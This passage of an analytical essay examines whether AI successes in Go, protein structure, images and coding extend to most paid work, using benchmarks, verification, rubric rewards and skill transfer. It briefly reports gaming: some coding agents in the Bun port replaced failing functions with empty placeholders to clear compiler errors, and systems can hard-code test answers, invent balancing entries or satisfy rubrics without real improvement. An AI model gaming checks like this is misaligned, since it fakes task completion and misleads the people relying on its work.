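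Researchers are making progress on keeping a person's appearance consistent across repeated image edits. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) describes a model that kept a chef recognisable through ten edits. When the researchers trained it without the component that protects identity, it still followed the instructions, but the chef gradually became a different person.

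A 3D model for a game has to run and animate well, as well as look convincing. Artists represent an object as a mesh, a surface made of small flat faces, which needs a clean structure and not too many faces. *Mesh BDF* (2026) reports that Trellis.2, a leading generator, typically produces over a million faces, and that the shape degrades badly when standard software reduces the number. *Mesh-Pro* (2026) found holes and fragmented surfaces in the output of several other systems. Both papers promote competing methods, which was a reason to pick unflattering examples. However, *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers mostly measure how 3D objects look and rarely test whether anyone can use them.

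### From autocompletion to coding agents

Code editors have long completed the names of variables and functions. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a language model with extra training on public code from the hosting site GitHub. GitHub used it in Copilot, an assistant that suggests whole lines and functions. Chatbots could soon write short programs from a description, but the programmer still had to run the code and paste any error messages back into the conversation. Coding agents, which spread from 2024, open and edit the project's files themselves, run the program, read the errors and try again.

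During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, including a great deal of public code. A programmer's comment often describes what the following lines do, so predicting those lines teaches the model to connect descriptions with code. The training text also contains bug reports, discussions and fixes. But a model trained only on prediction imitates typical code, including typical mistakes.

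Reinforcement learning then rewards code that works. Developers give the model a programming problem with a set of tests, which run its code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In one common scheme, the model makes several attempts, and each scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. For an agent, the steps include which files it opened and which commands it ran.

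The quality of the tests limits this training, because a program that merely returns the expected answers to the test inputs scores as well as one that solves the problem. Poster design can't be checked with such tests, but developers can train another model to imitate human ratings.

### Rising scores on flawed tests

SWE-bench, a benchmark released by academic researchers in October 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the report and the project's code as it was before a human fixed the problem. Its solution must pass hidden tests that the old code fails, and must not break anything that worked before.

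The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that software engineers had checked for fairness. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best agent software then available. That score isn't directly comparable with Claude 2's, since the selection removed many unfair problems. By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

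To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

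That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, because the projects are public and were in their training data. Flawed tests therefore lowered the models' scores, and memorised answers raised them.

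OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others let incomplete work pass. If 30% are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks.

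Better models surely account for much of the rise from 2% to 80%, but nobody can say exactly how much. Success on new work with no published solution is harder to dismiss.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

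Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set up about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once. One copy wrote or repaired a piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning.

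At first, copies interfered with each other's files, and none of the translated code worked. A later stage produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which are faults that stop code from being turned into a runnable program. When asked to remove them, some copies replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions, and the placeholders stopped appearing. He handled most problems by correcting the workflow and letting it repair the code.

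Bun's tests made this possible. They contain over a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, the same tests could run on the old and new versions. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

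Users and developers later found 19 new faults that a million checks had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Rust left a line out of the released version because the line was inside a check meant only for testing, and some web pages stopped updating properly.

Sumner's employer sells the model, so outside evidence is useful. Programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside, as one would expect if the new version were already on users' computers.

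The port shows that agents can do a very large professional job when the requirements are complete and a computer can check the result. Sumner still chose the strategy, watched the workflows and decided when to merge. Translating a program is also unusual work, because the old program already defines nearly everything the new one should do.

A smaller job, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), went worse. A researcher asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, using the research paper and the original site. It quickly produced a working page, but many of the predictions differed widely from the original's and some features were missing. The lack of a test suite wasn't the only difference from Bun, since the researcher spent at most an hour on the attempt and used an older AI model. But a good test suite would catch this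 kind of failure, in which a page runs but shows the wrong numbers.

### One model, many skills

If every task needed its own specialized system like AlphaFold, matching humans across the tasks in the O*NET database would take almost 19,000 research projects, many of them for tasks too small to repay the cost. With a general model, developers can spread the cost of training over all its uses. Improving the model at one task may also improve it at another, and developers may find that it can do things they never trained it for. The extrapolation argument is much more plausible if general models can cover most tasks.

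Image generation offers some support. In the *GenOlympiad* tests, GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled an image model's strict score by rewriting its prompts, while PromptEnhancer-32B, a model specialised in rewriting prompts, made almost no difference. Here progress in language improved image generation, though through two models working together rather than one model with both skills.

General models have also become good at spotting generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 general models on the images from the earlier experiment on people. In June 2026 the best model scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their twenties, who averaged 88.5%. Four weeks later GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Specialised detectors do well on images from generators included in their training data but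 worse on images from new generators.

The same results show how uneven general models are. Kimi K3, reportedly among the best at coding, came twelfth at 80.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.0%, far below a cheaper model from the same company, because it called most real photographs fake. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different labelled examples at the start, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once, partly because of random variation between runs.

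A model with many skills may not have learned them together. Developers used huge numbers of captioned images to teach models to draw, and public code and software tests to teach them to program. A general model can have both skills even if training in one did little to improve the other. If most skills need their own data and their own way of scoring attempts, developers still have to work through the economy task by task, even if they combine all the skills in one model.

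Epoch AI expects AI to improve more slowly at writing than at programming because writing is hard to score and companies have less to gain from better AI writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs and only 350,000 writing jobs, which pay roughly half as much. An Epoch AI researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 write a newsletter article from survey results, then gave it two rounds of feedback with around forty comments. The draft still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start from scratch.

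## Whether these successes are a fair sample of human work

Go, protein structure prediction, image generation and programming overlap with only a few of the almost 19,000 tasks in the O*NET database. Premise 3 of the extrapolation argument is that the other tasks resemble these four in the ways that determine whether AI's methods work. The four successes support a forecast about all paid work if they are typical of it, but they support much less if researchers got to them first because they were unusually suitable for AI.

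### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers treated each early success as a first step towards full machine intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the researchers to someone claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Calling a success a first step assumes that the goal can be reached and that the same approach will reach it, which is what the researchers needed to show.

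In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, repeats the comparison and applies the objection to modern AI. The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop that Mitchell opened, people who hold this belief think progress in any one domain of AI is ultimately progress towards AI that works in every domain. Mitchell found the belief in publicity for IBM's Deep Blue chess computer and Watson system, and for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

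Mitchell thinks the main obstacle is common sense, which includes the basic knowledge of objects, causes and other people that infants have. She also argues that neural networks often learn shortcuts, or patterns in the training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. A benchmark's name can hide this problem. When machines outscored people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, but the test covered only a limited kind of question.

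The monkey comparison is persuasive because we know how far away the moon is and that climbing won't get there, but we don't have comparable knowledge about AI. Early successes do sometimes lead to much larger ones. The Wright brothers' first flight, in 1903, lasted twelve seconds, and aeroplanes working on the same principles crossed the Atlantic sixteen years later. Treating early successes as proof is a fallacy, but they can still be evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how people chose the tasks.

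Dreyfus was less convincing when he named things machines could not do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, a game robots have since played.

### Tasks with little data

Richard Ngo, replying to Mitchell, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it was wrong to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it was capable of few-shot learning, which means picking up a task from a handful of examples in the user's instructions, without any change to the model's weights. A user might type in three customer complaints, each labelled with the department that should handle it, and then a fourth for the model to label. AlphaGo's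 policy network, by contrast, learned its one task from 30 million positions.

Few-shot learning also gives a better sample of human work, because users could try GPT-3 on tasks its developers had never considered, whereas developers choose in advance what a specialised system will do. But GPT-3 learned from text, so few-shot learning may help much less with tasks that are poorly recorded in writing, such as calming a frightened horse.

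Mitchell also argues that things people find hard, such as Go, can be easy for machines. Ngo replied that mathematics and physics might then be easy for them too. General models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which supports his point, although Olympiad contestants, unlike researchers, know that every problem has a solution.

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* points out that even narrow methods generalize a little, since DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, a program that learned board games and Atari games without being given the rules. It also estimates that if chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, then GPT-3 is a thousand times more general than chess and a hundred times less general than a person. These figures are guesses, and they put GPT-3 closer to a person than to chess only when the gaps are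 measured in multiples, since in percentage points GPT-3 is about 1 from chess and 99 from a person. The review accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, because researchers tend to tune their methods to the tasks they study, which makes an advance look broader than it is.

In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions, self-driving cars and housekeeping robots among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, so the first example has held up less well than her point about brittleness. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, Hassabis says that a system can solve Olympiad problems and still get elementary mathematics wrong when the wording of a question changes slightly.

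### How DeepMind chooses problems

DeepMind doesn't pick its problems at random. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, listed three features that make a problem suitable for AI, and he gave Manyika much the same list:

- an enormous number of possible solutions, far too many to try one by one
- a clear objective, meaning a quantity that the system can try to raise or lower
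- plenty of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can generate more, and ideally both

Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and an average protein could in theory fold into about 10^300 shapes. Go has a clear objective, winning, and its rules work as a perfect simulator. Data was more limited for proteins. As Hassabis and Manyika discuss, biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over thirty to forty years with very expensive equipment, which Hassabis considers "just about enough". With far fewer structures, AlphaFold 2 might have failed, as most attempts to predict RNA structures still do.

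Image generation and code share most of these features, and in all four cases somebody can check a result cheaply.

| | Objective in training | Data or simulator | How people check a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Win the game | Expert games, then self-play under exact rules | Count the board at the end |
| Protein structure | Reduce the distance from measured atom positions | Public archive of structures, and sequence databases | Compare with a structure that a laboratory has already solved |
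| Images | Predict the noise added to a picture | Huge numbers of captioned images | Look at the picture |
| Code | Predict text, then pass tests | Public code, and problems with tests | Run the tests |

Image generation fits the pattern least well. Nobody can write a formula for a good illustration, and two art directors may disagree about the same picture. Developers avoided this problem by training the network to predict the noise added to images. A system can therefore learn a task without a clear objective, provided that people have recorded enough examples of it. This weakens the sampling objection considerably, but going beyond imitation usually requires some way to tell better attempts from worse ones.

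Hassabis says that many problems fit his description, including fusion, weather and materials design, but he doesn't claim that most jobs do. DeepMind also prefers problems whose solution would open up new areas of research. Offices don't choose their everyday work that way. DeepMind's record shows how well AI does on problems that experts selected because they suited AI.

### Tasks that are easy to check

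The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a broader claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks ease of verification into five properties:

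- **Agreement.** Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- **Speed.** Checking a solution takes seconds.
- **Scale.** A developer can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise.** The score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- **Graded scores.** It is easy to rank solutions, as well as to pass or fail them.

Graded scores matter because a system needs some sign that it is getting closer. A computer can instantly check two proposed factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but a system can learn little from a wrong guess, which gives almost no hint of where to look next.

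People can also make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of tests for a program. Similarly, Bun's million checks were used to test the Rust port, and CASP, the protein-prediction contest, compares predictions with laboratories' unpublished structures.

At the other extreme, some claims take much longer to check than to make. Anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but Wei notes that finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

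His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. Yet he says that benchmarks without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular. Researchers therefore have few failures on hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the successes on easy-to-check ones, and the high success rate alone can't show that easy checking caused it. The law is also hard to disprove because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can always call an unsolved task impossible.

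*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes the same pattern, and attributes agents' rapid progress in programming, mathematics and web search to a loop of producing something, checking it and trying again. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, agrees that tasks that are easier to measure are easier to automate, but adds that AI beat people at some tasks because people were never very good at them. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, because evolution didn't equip the brain for arithmetic. Chess falls somewhere between arithmetic and the tasks the brain evolved to do. If this is right, the milestones are unrepresentative in a second way, because they favor tasks that people do poorly.

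### Accounts, teams and research plans

Paid tasks differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions. Reconciling accounts meets most of them. A bookkeeper compares a company's records with its bank statement and explains every difference. Suppose the records show £10,000 and the bank statement shows £10,450. A cheque for £500 hasn't cleared, and the bank has charged a £50 fee that nobody has recorded. Since 10,000 + 500 − 50 = 10,450, the accounts agree.

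Reconciling accounts can involve searching a very large number of possibilities, as Hassabis's criteria require. If a customer has 30 unpaid invoices and sends a single payment, it might cover any of over a billion combinations of invoices. Developers could generate artificial accounts with known errors to serve as a rough simulator. A computer can check the arithmetic immediately, but a system could make the totals agree by inventing a "miscellaneous" item of £450, much as a program can pass a software test by hard-coding the expected answer. To catch that, somebody must compare the entries with cheques and invoices, and may have to phone the customer.

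Managing a team meets almost none of the conditions. A manager's aims include output, keeping good staff and treating people fairly, and two competent managers may weigh these differently. The results of a decision take months to appear and are hard to attribute, since sales may fall after a reorganisation for unrelated reasons. A Go program can return to move 40 and try something else, but a manager can't repeat last year with the same people and a different decision. Few records show what managers said, what they knew at the time and what followed. O*NET rates managing laboratory teams as more important to a biochemist's job than determining protein structures, the part that AI has mastered and that suited its methods.

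Some of a manager's work is easy to check, such as drawing up a rota in which nobody works two shifts at once. A general model may also give sensible advice about a dispute because it has trained on a lot of writing about disputes. Hassabis's criteria and Wei's law allow for that, but they imply that developers will find it harder to train a system to get reliably better at managing, because developers have no quick way to tell which advice worked.

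Planning research lies somewhere between the two. Scientists have published many thousands of papers that a model can learn from, and experts can often spot a bad plan. But the real test is carrying the plan out, which may take a year and a laboratory. Hassabis and Manyika discuss choosing the question, which Hassabis considers the hardest part of science. To test for the creativity this requires, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That is a clear test for one discovery that physicists have already made, but a scientist planning next year's work has no similar test.

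### Scoring work with rubrics

However, developers are trying to make more kinds of work easy to check. One way is to use a rubric, which lists the features that good work should have and gives each a weight, like the marking scheme for an essay exam. If a language model can apply the rubric, it can score thousands of attempts without a human marker, and developers can use reinforcement learning on work that has no single right answer.

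Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this with medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, labelled essential (with a weight of 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In the simplest version, a second model checks each criterion and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

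Suppose a patient asks about chest pain and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. The answer tells the patient to get urgent help (essential), fails to ask about other symptoms (important), uses plain language (optional) and avoids guessing at a diagnosis (pitfall). The reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.76. Under this scheme, a software test is a rubric with a single criterion.

The method worked best when the judge model used the whole rubric to give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way and compared it with one trained on the judge's marks without a rubric. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more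 convincing because those questions have fixed answers. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may come from answers that suited its biases.

Another experiment in the paper shows how much the method depends on expert knowledge. Training on the judge's marks alone gave a score of 23.9% on part of HealthBench. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and those it wrote with one gave 35.9%, about the same as rubrics written by people (34.8%). In the main experiments, one generic rubric for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question. So a model can write the marking scheme, but it writes a better one when somebody has supplied a good answer. Across the economy, that means collecting good answers for each kind of work,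 which takes less effort than building a simulator but still a lot.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that evaluators have applied expert rubrics to professional reasoning and to replicating published research, and that developers now train models with rubrics in areas without checkable answers. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) extend this training to agents, with guidance from subject experts, in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a paper for a conference on AI in finance.

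*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes models trained to write plans for a wide range of research goals. Human experts judged the machine learning plans, and a panel of leading AI models judged the rest. Judges preferred the trained models' plans on many criteria, but the plans also became more complicated, perhaps because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy items on a checklist. The researchers didn't carry out any of the plans, so nobody knows whether the preferred ones would have led to better science.

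Rubrics make it possible to train AI on more kinds of work, so the list of checkable tasks will probably grow. But rubrics often measure something easier to mark than the result people care about. For example, a grader can use a rubric to score a manager's written reply to an unhappy employee without knowing whether the employee will still be there next spring. This may not matter much if work that looks good usually turns out well, but if it often doesn't, a system may learn to satisfy the rubric without getting better at the job.

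### Milestones chosen afterwards

People usually draw up lists of AI milestones once they know the results. An article about four successes could read the same whether researchers had tried five hard problems or fifty, though solving four out of five would be more impressive. The reader also needs to know about the failures, which people rarely commemorate.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose that before hearing about the four successes, somebody gives a 30% chance that AI's methods extend to most paid work. Call this possibility H, and call the evidence of the four successes E. The updated probability is

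P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)].

If the methods do extend to most work, there is a 90% chance of seeing four such successes. If they don't, and people choose the milestones afterwards, the chance is still fairly high, say 60%, because some problems will suit the methods anyway and those are the ones people will list. The result is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 39%.

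Now suppose that somebody named four varied tasks beforehand, without considering whether they suited AI, and AI then mastered all four. If the methods don't extend to most work, this would be a surprising coincidence, with a chance of perhaps 10%. Then

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 79%.

The same four successes raise the probability by 9 points in one case and by 49 in the other. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Someone who thinks the four successes are too varied for the 60% figure might use 30% instead and get 56%. Applying the 39% calculation's update four times, once per success, would give 68%, but that would be a mistake because the successes share the same favourable conditions. After the first one, the others are less surprising even if the methods don't extend.

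The real record has elements of both cases. Go was a famous challenge long before AlphaGo, and CASP had been setting blind tests for 26 years when AlphaFold 2 succeeded, so nobody invented these targets afterwards. But researchers chose to work on them partly because they suited AI, and people who list milestones leave out targets that developers announced in advance and missed, such as self-driving cars by 2020. As evidence about most paid work, the four successes are therefore closer to the 39% case. General models raise the estimate somewhat, because users have tried them on many tasks that developers didn't select.

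Choosing the tasks before testing AI on them would give better evidence. Epoch AI suggests picking real tasks that people regularly do at work, testing AI on them and repeating the test as models improve. Testers could still skew the sample by picking only tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI urges benchmark designers to accept outputs that are hard to grade, because real-world work seldom has short right-or-wrong answers. The part of the economy the tasks come from also matters. Epoch AI points out that judging AI by chess would have led to absurd predictions in the 1990s. By some measures, people could do only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely.

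## Whether gains in one skill come with gains in others

Nobody can test AI on every task in the O*NET database, but if AI's skills improve together, results on a few dozen tasks are good evidence about the rest. Researchers test whether progress carries over from task to task (premise 4) by comparing models' scores on many benchmarks, and by training a model on one subject and testing it on another.

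### One number for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, rates general models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped curve σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

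Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4. For GPT-4o, 4 × (1.77 − 2.2) = −1.72, which the logistic curve converts to a score of 15%. For GPT-5, 4 × (2.65 − 2.2) = 1.8, which converts to 86%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 3.0 and the same slope, the two models would score 1% and 20%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 71 percentage points on the first benchmark and 19 on the second.

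A program estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, by finding the values that bring the formula's scores closest to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. For example, if GPT-4 and GPT-4o both have scores on an easy benchmark, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 both have scores on a hard one, GPT-4o's scores make it possible to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. The spacing of the scale depends on the choice of formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

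The formula, which gives each model a single number, C, accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It could have fitted badly if skills were unrelated, because no value of C could give a model a high score in maths and a low one in code on two equally difficult benchmarks. But these percentages measure how well the formula fits scores that the program had already used, which is easier than predicting new ones.

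Claude models are an exception, having done better than the formula's estimate on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on different skills.

### How much a single factor explains

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis can be used to look for the same pattern in AI. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. With five benchmarks, the first component would capture about 20% of the variation if the scores were unrelated and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

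Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component captured 90% of the variation between 19 models on five benchmarks of maths, code, science and general knowledge. The usual figure for human tests is 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75%. Krakauer also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found 66%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider range of benchmarks and found about half; one component usually captures less when an analysis covers more kinds of test.

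These figures partly reflect the passage of time. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, whether or not the skills are related. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

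Krakauer tried to reduce this problem by analysing models from each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released in the following months, and 64% among four released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. General ability may have become less dominant as labs specialised, but four models are far too few to establish that, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

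Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for a model's number of weights. When Kearns modelled size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the new statistical model was better at predicting scores on benchmarks it hadn't seen. This is consistent with premise 4, because if making a model bigger improves all its skills at once, developers still get many improvements for one investment, as Ngo's emphasis on scale would suggest. But bigger models usually also train on more data of every kind.

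Researchers disagree about what remains after the first factor. Epoch AI's second component gives high values to models that are good at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced maths. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so the component is called "Claudiness", but it is only borderline significant. Krakauer's second component explains about 7% of the variation and separates code and school-level maths problems from harder maths and science. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and models.

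### Why skills might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and developers pay for progress on many skills because customers want models that do many things.

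In the deep world, improving a model's maths would also improve its bookkeeping. In the contingent world, bookkeeping would need its own training, and progress would continue only while investors kept paying for it. AI could still learn to do most tasks that way, but the forecast would depend much more on premise 5, that developers will keep adding resources.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence that AI skills improve together only because developers work on each of them, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, though they might do so even if skills transferred well. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* points out that the best models for software engineering are trained on very general data and are often good at other tasks. This could be true whether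 or not skills transfer well, since general data includes material on many tasks.

Correlations between benchmarks also leave out specialised systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, because a system like AlphaGo can't attempt a science exam. These systems are the clearest cases of great skill at one task with none at others. Ho and colleagues also say that their benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful tasks. A high correlation between maths and code scores is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would negotiate a lease.

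### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments can distinguish the two worlds better than correlations can, because researchers control what a model learns. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, on maths problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and another learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. The table gives some of their scores, in per cent.

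| | Before training | Reinforcement learning on maths | Imitating maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies became much better at maths, but the copy trained to imitate solutions got worse at code and at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found the same contrast between the two training methods. So we can't tell from a high maths score alone whether a model's other skills have improved.

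Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether maths itself caused such gains in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 competition maths problems, and its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. They then trained another copy on 5,000 chat requests, using rewards from a model of human preferences. This copy scored 82.3% on HumanEval and almost matched the maths-trained copy on MATH500. Training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in maths and code. One explanation is that the model had already learned a lot of maths and programming from text, and that almost any sensible training would help it use that knowledge.

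The results were different for conversation. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons, the maths-trained copy 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%. Training on chat helped with checkable tasks more than training on checkable tasks helped with chat.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance but less transfer overall. It compared 18 models before and after further reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in others. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model, one on maths, one on code, and one on other subjects that require knowledge and judgement. Training on maths or code improved performance in the other, but not in law, finance or medicine. Training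 on the third group of subjects improved performance in both maths and code.

If this imbalance holds for larger models, it weakens the extrapolation argument, because checkable tasks are the easiest to use for reinforcement learning.

Other experiments give mixed results:

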